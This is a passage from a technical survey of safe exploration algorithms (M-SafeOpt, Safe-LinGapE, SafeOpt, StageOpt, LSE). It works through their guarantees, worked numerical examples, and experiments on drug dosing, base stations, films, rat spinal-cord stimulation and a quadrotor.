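A learner can avoid the excess doses if it knows more about the slopes. Losalka and Scarlett (2024), in *No-Regret Algorithms for Safe Bayesian Optimization with Monotonicity Constraints*, assume a known minimum slope $m$ for toxicity and a known maximum slope $K$ for the effect. Suppose that at the largest certified dose the toxicity is at least $\ell$ and the effect is at most $u$. Toxicity must then reach the limit within a further $(\gamma-\ell)/m$ units of dose. If the effect also rises with the dose, the largest safe effect is at most

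$$u + \frac{K(\gamma - \ell)}{m}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.3$, $\ell = 0.25$, $m = 0.2$, $K = 1$ and $u = 0.1$, this ceiling is 0.35. Once another drug has a certified effect above 0.35, the learner can drop this one without ever having exceeded the limit. Their algorithm, M-SafeOpt, applies this idea to Gaussian-process models. With an additional check, it also works if the effect falls again at high doses.

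Losalka and Scarlett argue that an assumption of this kind is essential to their goal of losing little reward during testing. If the toxicity curve runs flat $\epsilon$ below the limit, telling it from a curve just above the limit takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ tests, and $\epsilon$ can be arbitrarily small. Their theorem bounds the reward lost, not the number of tests needed to identify the best drug, so it doesn't show whether a method that knows the slopes needs fewer tests than one that may exceed the limit.

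In a simulated trial of two drugs given together, M-SafeOpt approached the best safe combination without testing an unsafe one. But the readings had no noise, and Losalka and Scarlett computed the slopes from the true curves, which would be unknown in a real trial. When they gave the algorithm wrong slopes, overly cautious values slowed it down. Overly optimistic values made it faster in this simulation, but in general they could make it discard the best option. Wrong slopes don't lead to unsafe doses, because M-SafeOpt certifies doses from its confidence bounds on toxicity and uses the slopes only to decide which options to drop or explore further.

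## Linear bandits with arms that can be pulled at partial strength

In both drug models, testing one drug gives no information about the others, so the learner has to work towards each drug's limit separately. Shang and colleagues instead consider arms that share features. Their example is a telecommunications company that wants to find the best way to divide power among its base stations. The company can run a trial, and its cost hardly matters as long as it finds the best configuration, but customers must get a minimum quality of service throughout.

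An arm is a vector $x$ of $d$ numbers. The learner pulls it at a strength $g$ between 0 and 1 and observes a reward and a risk,

$$r = g\,x^\top\theta + \text{noise}, \qquad s = g\,x^\top\mu + \text{noise},$$

where the vectors $\theta$ and $\mu$ are unknown and the same for every arm. The pull is safe if

$$g\,x^\top\mu \le h$$

for a known limit $h > 0$. (Shang and colleagues write this with both signs reversed, as a safety value that must stay above a negative threshold, and one of their formulas has the inequality the wrong way round.) A strength of zero is always safe. The base-station example therefore fits best if $x$ lists changes from the current power settings, $g$ is the fraction of each change that the company makes, and the risk is the drop in service quality.

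The learner starts out knowing one strength $g_0$ at which every arm is safe. All its pulls must be safe with probability at least $1-\delta_s$. The arm and strength it returns must have a reward within $\epsilon$ of the best safe reward with probability at least $1-\delta_r$. The linear drug model is essentially the special case in which each arm has its own coordinate.

### How Safe-LinGapE works

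The algorithm, Safe-LinGapE, has two phases. The first is forced exploration, in which the learner pulls randomly chosen arms at strength $g_0$. It then estimates $\theta$ and $\mu$ by least squares, with a small penalty on large estimates. Let $A$ be the sum of $g^2xx^\top$ over all pulls, plus a multiple of the identity matrix for the penalty. With high probability, the estimated full-strength risk of arm $x_k$ is off by at most $\beta\|x_k\|_{A^{-1}}$, where $\beta$ grows very slowly with the number of pulls. The learner therefore assigns the arm a cautious strength

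$$\hat g_k = \min\left\{1,\ \frac{h}{x_k^\top\hat\mu + \beta\|x_k\|_{A^{-1}}}\right\},$$

or 1 if the denominator isn't positive. SAFEBAI-LINEAR sets its next dose by the same rule, except that here the margin of error depends on the pulls of all the arms.

The second phase uses LinGapE, an algorithm without safety constraints introduced in *Fully adaptive algorithm for pure exploration in linear bandits* (Xu, Honda and Sugiyama, 2017). It was designed for problems in which a poor arm can be the most informative one. In the paper's example, the arms are $(1,0)$, $(1,0.01)$ and $(0,1)$, and $\theta = (2, 0.01)$. The first two arms earn 2 and 2.0001. The third earns almost nothing, but pulling it directly measures the second coordinate of $\theta$, which determines the difference between the other two. An algorithm that stops pulling arms once it has ruled them out as the best would lose this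 source of information.

Write $z_k = \hat g_k x_k$ for an arm at its cautious strength. In each round, the learner takes the arm $z_i$ with the highest estimated reward and looks for its most dangerous rival, the arm $z_j$ with the largest value of

$$(z_j - z_i)^\top\hat\theta + C\,\|z_j - z_i\|_{A^{-1}}.$$

This is the rival's estimated advantage plus the uncertainty about it. $C$ plays the same role for rewards as $\beta$ does for risks. If the largest value is at most $\epsilon$, the learner stops and returns $z_i$. Otherwise it pulls the arm that best reduces the uncertainty about the difference between $z_i$ and the rival with the largest value.

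To find that arm, the learner writes the difference as a weighted sum of the available arms, $z_i - z_j = \sum_k w_k z_k$, with $\sum_k|w_k|$ as small as possible. If it divides $n$ pulls in proportion to the $|w_k|$ and the noise has standard deviation 1, the standard error of the estimated difference is about

$$\frac{\sum_k |w_k|}{\sqrt n}.$$

In each round the learner pulls the arm that is furthest behind its share of pulls. An arm at strength $g$ needs a weight $1/g$ times as large as at full strength. If one arm has nearly all the weight, the number of pulls therefore grows as $1/g^2$, as it did with doses. This is why the learner always pulls an arm at its cautious strength rather than a lower one.

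Shang and colleagues chose this kind of algorithm partly because algorithms that model the problem as a game against the most confusing alternative are built on a lower bound, which was unclear under safety constraints.

### The shortfall from a cautious strength

The second phase compares the arms at their cautious strengths, which may be well below the largest safe ones. Let $r_*$ be the best safe reward, $g_*$ the largest safe strength of the arm that earns it, and $\hat g_*$ that arm's cautious strength. By Proposition 6 of Shang and colleagues, with probability at least $1-\delta_r$, the answer falls short of $r_*$ by at most

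$$\left(1 - \frac{\hat g_*}{g_*}\right) r_* + \epsilon.$$

Suppose arm P would earn 2 at full strength but is safe only up to strength 0.5, so its best safe reward is 1. Arm Q is safe at full strength and earns 0.8. If forced exploration gives P a cautious strength of 0.35, P seems to offer only 0.7, and the learner returns Q, which is the wrong arm. The shortfall of 0.2 is still within the 0.3 that the proposition allows.

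More pulls in the second phase can't correct this, because the analysis fixes the strengths at the end of the first. The stopping rule doesn't catch the problem either, because it depends only on the uncertainty about rewards at the cautious strengths. SAFEBAI-LINEAR would have kept P, because it also accounts for the largest dose that might still be safe.

The proposition's condition for safe pulls is stricter than it needs to be. The proof adds up a separate chance of error for each pull, so the error probability $\delta'$ used for the cautious strengths must be at most roughly $\delta_s - \delta_r$ divided by a bound on the number of pulls. Shang and colleagues set $\delta'$ to 0.001 in experiments whose runs lasted thousands of pulls, so no $\delta_s$ below 1 would satisfy the condition. But the margin of error for $\mu$ covers all arms at once. If it holds at the end of forced exploration,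 every cautious strength is safe, however often the learner uses it. The chance of any unsafe pull is then at most $\delta'$, so the learner could set $\delta' = \delta_s$.

### How long forced exploration must last

Theorem 7 of Shang and colleagues gives a length of forced exploration that brings the total shortfall below $\epsilon$. The idea is to allow half of $\epsilon$ for caution and leave the other half for the second phase. The risk estimate can be too high by its margin of error, and the learner then adds the margin again, so

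$$\frac{\hat g_*}{g_*} \ \ge\ \frac{x_*^\top\mu}{x_*^\top\mu + 2\beta\|x_*\|_{A^{-1}}},$$

where $x_*$ is the best arm at full strength. If the learner pulls the arms in turn $T$ times in all, the loss from caution is at most $\epsilon/2$ once

$$T \ \ge\ \frac{4\beta^2}{g_0^2\,\kappa}\left(\frac{\|x_*\|}{x_*^\top\mu}\right)^2\left(\frac{2r_*}{\epsilon} - 1\right)^2.$$

Here $\kappa$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the average of $xx^\top$ over the arms. It measures how well the arms cover their worst-covered direction. Shang and colleagues suggest choosing the forced pulls by E-optimal design, which makes this eigenvalue as large as possible.

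This version follows the proof in the paper's appendix. The printed theorem also includes a correction for drawing the arms at random, but the correction is always larger than the eigenvalue it is subtracted from. The difference is negative for every set of arms, so the printed condition can't be used. In a standard bound, the correction would shrink as the phase gets longer.

Shang and colleagues say that the difficulty depends on how unsafe the best direction is. The best arm's risk is in the denominator, so for the same $g_0$ and $r_*$ a steeper risk shortens the phase. This is because the cautious strength is too low by about the relative error of the risk estimate, and an error of 0.1 is 10% of a risk of 1 but only 5% of a risk of 2.

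The starting strength $g_0$ has to be safe for every arm, so a risky arm can still lengthen the phase by forcing $g_0$ down. If the best arm is the riskiest, and $g_0$ is a fixed fraction of its largest safe strength, the two effects cancel. If another arm is the riskiest, it only lengthens the phase, because the learner has to pull every arm at a lower strength. Shang and colleagues use a single $g_0$ for simplicity, and a learner given a separate safe strength for each arm could avoid much of this delay.

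The formula applies only if the best arm is unsafe at full strength. For an arm with almost no risk, the learner only has to show that the risk at full strength is below $h$, so the phase is not endless.

With the noise and penalty from their experiments, three unit vectors as arms, $g_0 = 0.2$, a best arm with risk 1, $r_* = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives about 340,000 forced pulls. Starting at $g_0 = 0.4$ would require about a quarter as many. Starting a hundred times lower would require at least ten thousand times as many, whereas in the drug example it added only one round to SAFEBAI-LINEAR. This is because SAFEBAI-LINEAR raises its doses as soon as it has certified that higher ones are safe, while Safe-LinGapE stays at $g_0$ for the whole phase. Many of the forced pulls are therefore due to the design of Safe-LinGapE rather than to the safety requirement.

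### When the most informative arm is unsafe

For their experiments, Shang and colleagues adapted a hard problem that Soare and colleagues introduced in 2014. By default, their version has four arms in three dimensions, with $\theta = (2,0,0)$. With the signs used here, $\mu = (0,1,0)$ and the limit is 0.5.

| Arm | Vector | Reward at full strength | Risk at full strength | Largest safe strength |
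|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $(1, 0, 0)$ | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | $(0, 1, 0)$ | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | $(0, 0, 1)$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | $(0.995, 0.0998, 0)$ | 1.99 | 0.0998 | 1 |

The learner has to tell arm 1 from arm 4. Pulling only these two gives weights of 1 and −1, which add up to 2 in absolute value. But the arms differ almost entirely in the second coordinate, which arm 2 measures directly. The difference is

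$$x_1 - x_4 \approx 0.005\,x_1 - 0.0998\,x_2,$$

and these weights add up to only 0.105. Since the number of pulls grows with the square of this sum, using arm 2 reduces it by a factor of about 360.

At half strength, each pull of arm 2 gives a quarter of the information. Its weight doubles, the sum rises to 0.205, and the learner needs 3.8 times as many pulls as one that ignores safety. The factor is slightly below 4 because arm 1 contributes a little at full strength. Even at a strength of 0.06, arm 2 would be more useful than a direct comparison of arms 1 and 4. Pulling at partial strength therefore saves many pulls here, compared with a rule that either allows or forbids each arm.

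In practice the learner doesn't know that 0.5 is safe. With 800 forced pulls at strength 0.2, the formula for the cautious strength typically gives about 0.35 for arm 2. If the strength stayed at 0.35, the factor would rise from 3.8 to nearly 8.

Over ten runs, Safe-LinGapE stopped after an average of 4,254.2 pulls and LinGapE after 1,914.7. None of Safe-LinGapE's pulls was unsafe, compared with 93.5% of LinGapE's. Shang and colleagues list 800 forced pulls for both algorithms but don't say whether the stopping times include them.

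The 93.5% of pulls that were unsafe must be a share of the second phase alone. If LinGapE's 1,915 pulls included the 800 forced ones, at most 1,115 could have come from the second phase, so the unsafe share of the total could be at most 58%, or 69% if the forced pulls were at full strength and the 200 or so of arm 2 were therefore unsafe too. The 93.5% also agrees with the weights above, which would give arm 2 about 95% of the pulls. The stopping times probably exclude the forced pulls too, but that isn't certain.

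If the stopping times exclude the forced pulls, the second phase took 2.2 times as long with safety as without. Adding 800 forced pulls to the safe run only, because LinGapE doesn't need them, raises the ratio to 2.6. If the stopping times include the forced pulls, the second phase lasted about 3,454 pulls with safety and 1,115 without, a ratio of 3.1. All three ratios are below the 3.8 expected at half strength, and caution should have made the ratio larger. Shang and colleagues don't discuss the discrepancy, and ten runs are too few to say much about its cause.

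In further runs, both algorithms' stopping times grew roughly in proportion to the dimension. The cautious strengths came closer to the true limits as forced exploration lasted longer.

This problem is a good test of how much the learner slows down when signals are weaker, but it doesn't test the shortfall in Proposition 6. The best arm carries no risk, so caution about arm 2 takes extra time but doesn't reduce the reward. The tolerance $\epsilon$ also equals the gap between arms 1 and 4, so either arm would have counted as a correct answer.

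### Two missing results

Shang and colleagues prove no lower bound, so it isn't clear how many pulls any safe learner would need. Later research has come closer to such a bound but hasn't proved one. *Safely Optimal*, by Das, Azize and Basu, derives lower bounds for problems in which each pull returns both a reward and costs, including linear bandits with several unknown constraints. Its algorithm, PRUNE, matches these bounds asymptotically. But the paper requires only the final recommendation to be safe, not the tests. Das and Basu don't require safe tests either, and only counted how often their algorithms' test allocations broke the constraints. LAGEX broke them least often overall, but it has no rule that keeps its tests within the limits.

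A lower bound for learners that may test anything also holds for safe learners, but it can be far too low. In the hard instance, it would be computed as if the learner could pull arm 2 at full strength, so it would not include the factor of 3.8.

The other missing result is an analysis of a learner that keeps updating its safe strengths during the second phase. Every pull in that phase also returns a risk reading, which the analysis of Safe-LinGapE doesn't use. Such a learner would be easy to keep safe, because the margin of error for $\mu$ can hold at all times simultaneously. Bounding its number of pulls is harder, because the available rewards rise with the strengths, and the leading arm, its rival and the best weights can all change. Shang and colleagues say that updating may shorten the run and cite their experiments as evidence, but none of the runs they report compares updated strengths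 with fixed ones.

Such analyses have long existed for learners that try to earn reward while learning. Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019), in *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, also begin with random pulls from a known safe set. Their learner then gradually expands its estimate of the safe set, and they bound the reward it loses. *Safe Quantum Stochastic Linear Bandits* (2026) adds a data-dependent rule for ending the initial phase. The learner repeats a known safe action until its lower bound on the unknown safety margin is large enough compared with its remaining uncertainty. A similar rule would be useful in Safe-LinGapE, because the length of the initial phase in Theorem 7 depends on $\theta$ and $\mu$, which the learner doesn't know.

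These bounds on lost reward don't apply to the number of pulls needed to identify the best arm. In the hard instance, the most informative arm gives no reward, so a learner designed to maximize reward has an incentive to avoid it.

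## SafeOpt: expanding outward from a known safe point

The methods in the last three sections assumed that the response was proportional to the dose, rose with it, or was linear in known features. Many responses fit none of these assumptions. A pump's vibration, for example, may peak at a resonant speed and fall beyond it. SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues published in 2015, needs only limits on how fast the response can change and how complex it can be.

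The learner must find the input that maximizes $f$ over a finite set $D$. Testing $x$ returns $f(x)$ plus noise, and every tested input must satisfy $f(x) \ge h$, so $f$ is both the reward and the safety value. In spinal-cord stimulation, for example, the muscle response should be as strong as possible and must never fall below a minimum. The learner starts with a seed set $S_0$, a Lipschitz constant $L$ and a bound on the RKHS norm of $f$.

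### How far safe tests can lead

Suppose the learner can measure $f$ at any certified input to within $\epsilon$. It can then vouch for a value of $f(x')-\epsilon$ at $x'$, and the Lipschitz rule lets it certify other inputs nearby. From a set $S$, one step of this kind leads to

$$R_\epsilon(S) = S \cup \{x \in D : f(x') - \epsilon - L\,d(x',x) \ge h \ \text{ for some } x' \in S\}.$$

Repeating the step from $S_0$ until it adds no new points gives the reachable set $\bar R_\epsilon(S_0)$. Sui and colleagues judge a safe learner against the reachable optimum $f^*_\epsilon$, the highest value of $f$ in this set.

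No learner with accuracy $\epsilon$ can promise more. Take an input $x$ outside the reachable set. The measurements are compatible with a function that lies $\epsilon$ below $f$ at every reachable input and falls from there at the full rate $L$. That function is below the threshold at $x$. A learner that must be safe on both functions has to leave $x$ untested. (This assumes that the Lipschitz constant is all that connects tested inputs with untested ones. A learner who knew that $f$ was linear could often go further.)

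For example, let $f(x) = 1-x$ for inputs between 0 and 1, with a threshold of 0, an accuracy of 0.1 and a start at 0. With $L=1$, the learner certifies every input with $1 - 0.1 - x \ge 0$, so it reaches 0.9 in a single step. The inputs between 0.9 and 1 are also safe, but the learner can't certify them at this accuracy because the possible measurement error at 0.9 equals the margin above the threshold.

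Now suppose the learner assumes $L=2$ to be cautious. From $x'$ it can move only to $x' + (0.9-x')/2$, so each step halves the remaining distance, from 0.9 to 0.45 to 0.225. In general, each step multiplies the distance by $1-1/L$. If the inputs form a grid, the learner also stops permanently once its next step would be shorter than the grid spacing.

| Assumed $L$ | Steps to come within 0.01 of the frontier, without a grid | Last input reached, spacing 0.01 | Last input reached, spacing 0.1 |
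|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 7 | 0.89 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 43 | 0.81 | 0 |

On a coarse grid, an overestimated constant can therefore slow the learner down and also shrink the reachable set. In the last case, the set shrinks to the seed alone.

### An unsafe valley hides whatever lies beyond it

Suppose the pump's vibration exceeds the limit at 1,700 rpm, where the machine resonates, but is well within it again at 2,200 rpm. A learner that starts at 1,000 rpm will never reach 2,200 rpm. Let $z$ be the unsafe speed. Since $f$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the margin at any slower speed $x'$ is less than $L\,d(x',z)$, which is too small to certify $z$ or anything beyond it. This holds even for $\epsilon = 0$, so more precise measurements don't help. If the learner can adjust other settings as well as speed, it may find a safe route around $z$.

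By the same calculation, a safe input $z$ also blocks expansion if its margin is positive but smaller than $\epsilon$. A slight gain in accuracy may then let the learner reach a new region, and the reachable optimum can improve sharply. A result within $\epsilon$ of $f^*_\epsilon$ may therefore be much worse than the best result possible with perfect measurements.

Sukhija, Turchetta and Lindner (2023) illustrate the problem with an example that has two separate safe regions. SafeOpt can't find the global optimum if it starts in the wrong one. A second seed in the other region would solve this, but without one the learner needs another way to stay safe. *GoSafe* (2021), a method for robots, monitors the robot's state during each trial and switches to a safe backup policy if danger is imminent. It can therefore try policies that might be unsafe and discover regions that SafeOpt can't reach.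 This works only if there is time to interrupt a bad trial before it causes harm, which is seldom the case once a patient has swallowed a drug.

### Which input SafeOpt tests next

SafeOpt models $f$ as a Gaussian process and keeps a confidence interval for every input, with lower end $\ell_t(x)$, upper end $u_t(x)$ and width $w_t(x)$. After each test it intersects the new interval with the old one, so the intervals never widen and an input certified as safe stays certified. The algorithm then computes three sets.

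The certified safe set $S_t$ contains every input that the Lipschitz rule certifies from some input in $S_{t-1}$, with $\ell_t$ as the lower bound.

The possible maximizers $M_t$ are the certified inputs that might still be the best, because their upper end is at least as high as the highest lower end in $S_t$. The possible expanders $G_t$ are the certified inputs that might still enlarge the safe set. An input $x$ belongs to $G_t$ if some uncertified $x'$ satisfies

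$$u_t(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h,$$

so that $x'$ would gain a certificate if $f(x)$ turned out to be as high as the model allows. SafeOpt tests whichever input in $M_t \cup G_t$ has the widest interval. When it stops, it returns the certified input with the highest lower end.

In the following snapshot, the settings are one unit apart, $L = 1$ and $h = 0$. Settings 0 to 3 have certificates and setting 4 doesn't.

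| Setting | Interval for $f$ | Width | Possible maximizer | Possible expander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 to 1.7 | 1.2 | no | no |
| 1 | 1.8 to 2.2 | 0.4 | yes | no |
| 2 | 1.5 to 2.4 | 0.9 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 0.3 to 1.3 | 1.0 | no | yes |

SafeOpt tests setting 3 because a value of 1 or more there would certify setting 4 as safe, even though setting 3 can't be the best, since setting 1 has a value of at least 1.8. The learner is most uncertain about setting 0, but SafeOpt doesn't test it because it can't be the best and testing it couldn't certify any new setting.

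A learner that always tests the most promising certified input would never choose setting 3. Because reward and safety are the same function, inputs at the edge of the safe set often have low rewards, so a learner that chooses inputs for high reward avoids the tests that would expand the set.

### What Theorem 1 guarantees

Let $\beta_t$ be the multiplier of the standard deviation in the confidence interval, as in the first section, and let $\gamma_t$ be the most information that $t$ tests could yield about $f$. Theorem 1 of Sui and colleagues says that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every test is safe, and the answer is within $\epsilon$ of the reachable optimum from test $t^*$ on. Here $t^*$ is the smallest number with

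$$\frac{t^*}{\beta_{t^*}^2\,\gamma_{t^*}} \ \ge\ \frac{C_1\left(|\bar R_0(S_0)| + 1\right)}{\epsilon^2}, \qquad C_1 = \frac{8}{\log(1+\sigma^{-2})}.$$

The factor $1/\epsilon^2$ is the usual scaling for precision $\epsilon$, and $C_1$ accounts for the noise (it is about $8\sigma^2$ when the noise is large). The information $\gamma_t$ measures how much there is to learn. For smooth kernels it grows far more slowly than $t$, because an observation at one input also gives information about nearby inputs.

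The multiplier $\beta_t$ can be very large. The 2015 paper sets

$$\beta_t^2 = 2B + 300\,\gamma_t \log^3(t/\delta),$$

where $B$ bounds the squared RKHS norm. With a norm of 2, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\gamma_t$ equal to only 1, the interval at the tenth test extends 211 standard deviations to either side. A learner with such intervals would certify next to nothing. The more recent formula in the first section gives a multiplier of about 3 in the same case, if the noise has variance 0.1.

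The remaining factor, $|\bar R_0(S_0)|$, is the number of inputs reachable with perfect measurements. It appears because the proof divides a run into stages during which the certified set stays the same. Within a stage, the uncertainty about the expanders falls until it is below $\epsilon$, and then either the set grows or no reachable inputs are left to add. In the worst case each stage adds a single input, so the proof allows one more stage than there are reachable inputs, with a full quota of tests for each stage.

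This makes the bound very sensitive to the grid. In the example $f(x) = 1-x$, suppose the noise variance is 0.1 and, for simplicity, $\beta_t$ stays at 4 and $\gamma_t$ at 5, although both grow. One stage then takes up to 27,000 tests. The bound is about 320,000 tests with 11 inputs and about 2.7 million with 101, although the function is the same and neighbouring inputs on the finer grid have nearly equal values.

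A different count seems to make the size of the reachable set an added term in the bound instead of a factor. The learner keeps its data when a new stage begins, so the inequality that limits uncertainty within a stage also holds over the whole run. The squared widths of all the intervals SafeOpt tests therefore add up to at most $C_1\beta_t^2\gamma_t$, so at most $C_1\beta_t^2\gamma_t/\epsilon^2$ tests can involve an interval wider than $\epsilon$. Whenever the widest relevant interval is narrower than $\epsilon$, the certified set grows at the next update or the search is over, and the set can grow at most $|\bar R_0(S_0)|$ times. For the grid of 101 inputs, the bound falls from 2.7 million to about 27,000.

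### Two complaints about SafeOpt

Despite the objection of Wang and colleagues, SafeOpt does have a stopping condition, as the first section explained. In symbols, it is

$$\max_{x \in M_t \cup G_t} w_t(x) \le \epsilon.$$

The algorithm makes no other use of $\epsilon$. Read literally, the condition can hold one update too early. A newly certified input may already have a narrow interval, because the model infers its value from its neighbours, and that input may be about to certify the next one. The proof allows for this case, since in it narrow intervals imply either that the set is about to grow or that the search is complete. A user should therefore also check that the certified set has stopped growing, which requires no further tests.

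SafeOpt can't certify the best safe option overall, and neither can any other safe learner with the same knowledge, because a better option may lie across a valley of unsafe ones. The algorithms of Wang and colleagues can certify the best drug overall because their models assume that toxicity only rises with the dose, which rules out such valleys.

Their other complaint, that SafeOpt may explore poor options too thoroughly, is better founded. In the example of $f(x)=1-x$, the best input is the starting point, with a value of 1. Once the learner knows that $f$ is 0.5 at the midpoint, the Lipschitz constant of 1 implies that $f$ can't exceed $0.5 + 0.5 = 1$ at any input up to 1, so expanding further can't improve the answer. SafeOpt still expands to 0.9, because it counts an input as a possible expander regardless of how good the new inputs could be. Some later methods expand only where doing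 so might reveal a better input.

### Films, rats and a quadrotor

Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with GP-UCB, which tests the input with the highest upper end of its confidence interval whether or not it is safe, and with SAFE-UCB, which applies the same rule only to inputs certified as safe. They first drew 100 random functions from a Gaussian process on a 50 by 50 grid of inputs and ran 100 tests from each of 100 random safe seeds per function. On average, SafeOpt came closer to the reachable optimum than SAFE-UCB, which sometimes got stuck because it avoided low-reward inputs at the edge of the safe set. GP-UCB made some unsafe tests and on average found inputs better than the reachable optimum, by a margin that measures how much reward the safety requirement put out of reach.

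The film experiment used MovieLens ratings of 1,682 films by 943 people. Sui and colleagues summarized each film by 20 numbers, based on the ratings of a training group. The tastes of that group served as the prior for a new user's tastes, so the new user's ratings were modeled as a Gaussian process with a linear kernel. A recommendation was safe if the user's rating was at least the average of all ratings. The algorithms ran for 300 rounds and could recommend only films that the user had rated.

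For one user, who had given *Return of the Jedi* 5 out of 5, SafeOpt then recommended *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*, all above the threshold. GP-UCB's fourth recommendation, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, was below it. Over all users, GP-UCB recommended a film below the threshold considerably sooner than the other two algorithms, which did so only very rarely. The experiment is a weak test of how well the algorithms find the best film, because with only five possible ratings they all found a top-rated one quickly.

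The spinal-cord experiment used recordings from injured rats. Each input was the position of two electrodes, described by four numbers, and the value was the resulting leg-muscle activity. Sui and colleagues fitted the kernel to 351 stimulations with 126 different configurations. Within 300 rounds, SafeOpt and SAFE-UCB safely explored a large part of the reachable set and obtained similar average responses, clearly higher than GP-UCB's. The fitted kernel gave all three algorithms a good estimate of how quickly the response changes from one configuration to the next. Someone testing a new implant would have to guess this before the first stimulation.

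None of these runs tests the theorem. Fiedler and colleagues infer from the descriptions that the 2015 experiments used a rule of thumb for the interval width, which would be unsurprising because the theoretical multiplier is in the hundreds.

The pump engineer couldn't use the original algorithm, because flow and vibration are different quantities. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) extended SafeOpt to a reward and any number of separate safety functions. At each step, the extended version tests the input with the widest interval for any of these functions. It keeps the guarantee relative to the reachable optimum, with the same factor for the size of the reachable set.

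In practice, Berkenkamp and colleagues dropped the Lipschitz constant, since a wrong value makes the algorithm either too conservative or unsafe. They instead certified an input as safe when the lower end of its own confidence interval was above the threshold. Sui and colleagues had already mentioned this option. They also had a guarantee for a version that accepts either this certificate or the Lipschitz one, with the size of the whole input set $D$ replacing that of the reachable set. Without the Lipschitz constant, Berkenkamp and colleagues could still prove safety, but found it hard to prove that the algorithm explores the whole reachable set.

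They tested this version on a real quadrotor, a small drone with four rotors, by tuning two parameters of its position controller. In each experiment, the drone had to move one metre sideways and was scored on its performance over five seconds. The constraint excluded parameters that performed significantly worse than the initial ones. The search range included values certain to cause a crash. With the multiplier simply set to 2, the algorithm found a fast and smooth controller in 30 experiments without testing an unsafe one.

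### StageOpt: expand first, optimize afterwards

When reward and safety are different quantities, the rule of testing the widest interval may compare intervals that have no common scale. If the engineer records flow in litres per minute instead of cubic metres per hour, the flow intervals become almost 17 times as wide, and the algorithm spends more of its tests on flow. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest rescaling the intervals. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) instead separates expanding the safe set from maximizing reward.

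The StageOpt algorithm first tests only possible expanders, again choosing the one with the widest interval, until every relevant safety interval is narrower than $\epsilon$. Then it uses GP-UCB to search the certified set for the best input. The first stage requires no reward measurements, so a physician can begin by asking only about comfort. In the second stage, any standard optimization method can replace GP-UCB, including one that learns from comparisons such as "this setting was better than the last".

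StageOpt has a guarantee for each stage. The theorem for the first says that all tests are safe and that the certified set covers the $\epsilon$-reachable set after a number of tests given by the same kind of formula as SafeOpt's, including the factor for the size of the reachable set. The theorem for the second concerns a separate tolerance $\zeta$ for the reward. After $Y$ tests, where

$$\frac{4\sqrt2}{\sqrt Y}\left(B\sqrt{\gamma_Y} + \sigma\sqrt{2\gamma_Y\left(\gamma_Y + 1 + \log(1/\delta)\right)}\right) \le \zeta,$$

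at least one tested input has a reward within $\zeta$ of the best in the certified set. The size of that set doesn't appear in this bound, except through its influence on $\gamma_Y$. The user can also choose a fine tolerance for safety and a coarse one for reward, or the reverse.

The second theorem guarantees that the learner tests a good input, but not that it can identify which one. However, the proof bounds the shortfall of each tested input by the width of its interval when GP-UCB chose it, and shows that these widths average at most $\zeta$. The learner can therefore return the input whose interval was narrowest when chosen. The claim that StageOpt needs fewer tests than SafeOpt rests on experiments. The theorems don't show it, since the largest part of the bound is the same for both.

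In simulations, Sui and colleagues drew 30 combinations of reward and safety functions for each setting, on a 25 by 25 grid of inputs, and ran 100 tests from each of 10 seeds. StageOpt ended its first stage when the certified set hadn't grown for 10 tests, or after at most 80 tests. Its certified set grew at least as fast as SafeOpt's, and it found the best inputs sooner. The two algorithms performed similarly in the first 40 tests, and the difference was small with only one safety function. The safety functions varied only a tenth as much as the reward, and SafeOpt's choice of the widest interval works poorly under that condition. Sui and colleagues don't say whether they rescaled the intervals for SafeOpt, so part of StageOpt's lead may be due to the choice of units.

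But a StageOpt run that ends early may have learned little about rewards, whereas SafeOpt has a sensible provisional answer at any time. StageOpt also doesn't address the complaint about exploring poor options, since it maps the whole reachable safe region before it starts optimizing reward.

Sui and colleagues also used StageOpt to treat a patient with tetraplegia. The patient did 564 gripping trials over ten weeks while an array of 32 electrodes stimulated the spinal cord. The algorithm chose the electrode patterns from comparisons between trials, and the team searched a narrow range of frequencies and amplitudes exhaustively. None of the patterns was unsafe. The physicians were confident that the algorithm had reached all the safe patterns after 300 to 400 trials, so expansion took up more than half of the experiment. After about 400 trials, the results were clearly better than those of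 the best pattern the physicians had chosen.

With one patient and no control, it is hard to tell how much of this improvement came from better patterns. Sui and colleagues acknowledge that the model assumes the patient's response to a given pattern stays the same. But ten weeks of gripping practice under stimulation might well strengthen the grip regardless of which patterns the algorithm chose, and so improve the results of later trials.

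## Mapping a threshold when only one side may be sampled

Sometimes the engineer only wants a map of the safe region. For the pump, the map would show which speeds keep the vibration within the limit, regardless of flow. This is a case of level-set estimation, in which the learner sorts inputs by whether a function lies above or below a threshold. Most research on level-set estimation lets the learner test on both sides of the threshold.

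### LSE: three classes and the most ambiguous input

*Active Learning for Level Set Estimation* (Gotovos, Casati and colleagues, 2013) uses the example of a boat that measures chlorophyll in a lake to find where algae exceed a harmful level. A bloom doesn't damage the boat, so the boat may measure anywhere, but each measurement takes time and battery power.

Their algorithm, LSE, models the function $f$ as a Gaussian process. Like SafeOpt, it keeps an interval from $\ell_t(x)$ to $u_t(x)$ for every input in a finite set $D$, and the intervals never widen. With a threshold $h$ and a tolerance $\epsilon$, it puts $x$ above the threshold once $\ell_t(x) + \epsilon > h$ and below it once $u_t(x) - \epsilon \le h$. Until then, $x$ is undecided. The next test goes to the undecided input with the largest ambiguity,

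$$a_t(x) = \min\{u_t(x) - h,\ h - \ell_t(x)\},$$

which is how far the interval extends past the threshold on its shorter side. In the following snapshot, $h = 1.3$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$.

| Location | Interval | Width | Class | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.25 to 1.90 | 0.65 | above | – |
| B | 0.80 to 1.80 | 1.00 | undecided | 0.50 |
| C | 0.20 to 1.60 | 1.40 | undecided | 0.30 |
| D | 0.30 to 1.10 | 0.80 | below | – |

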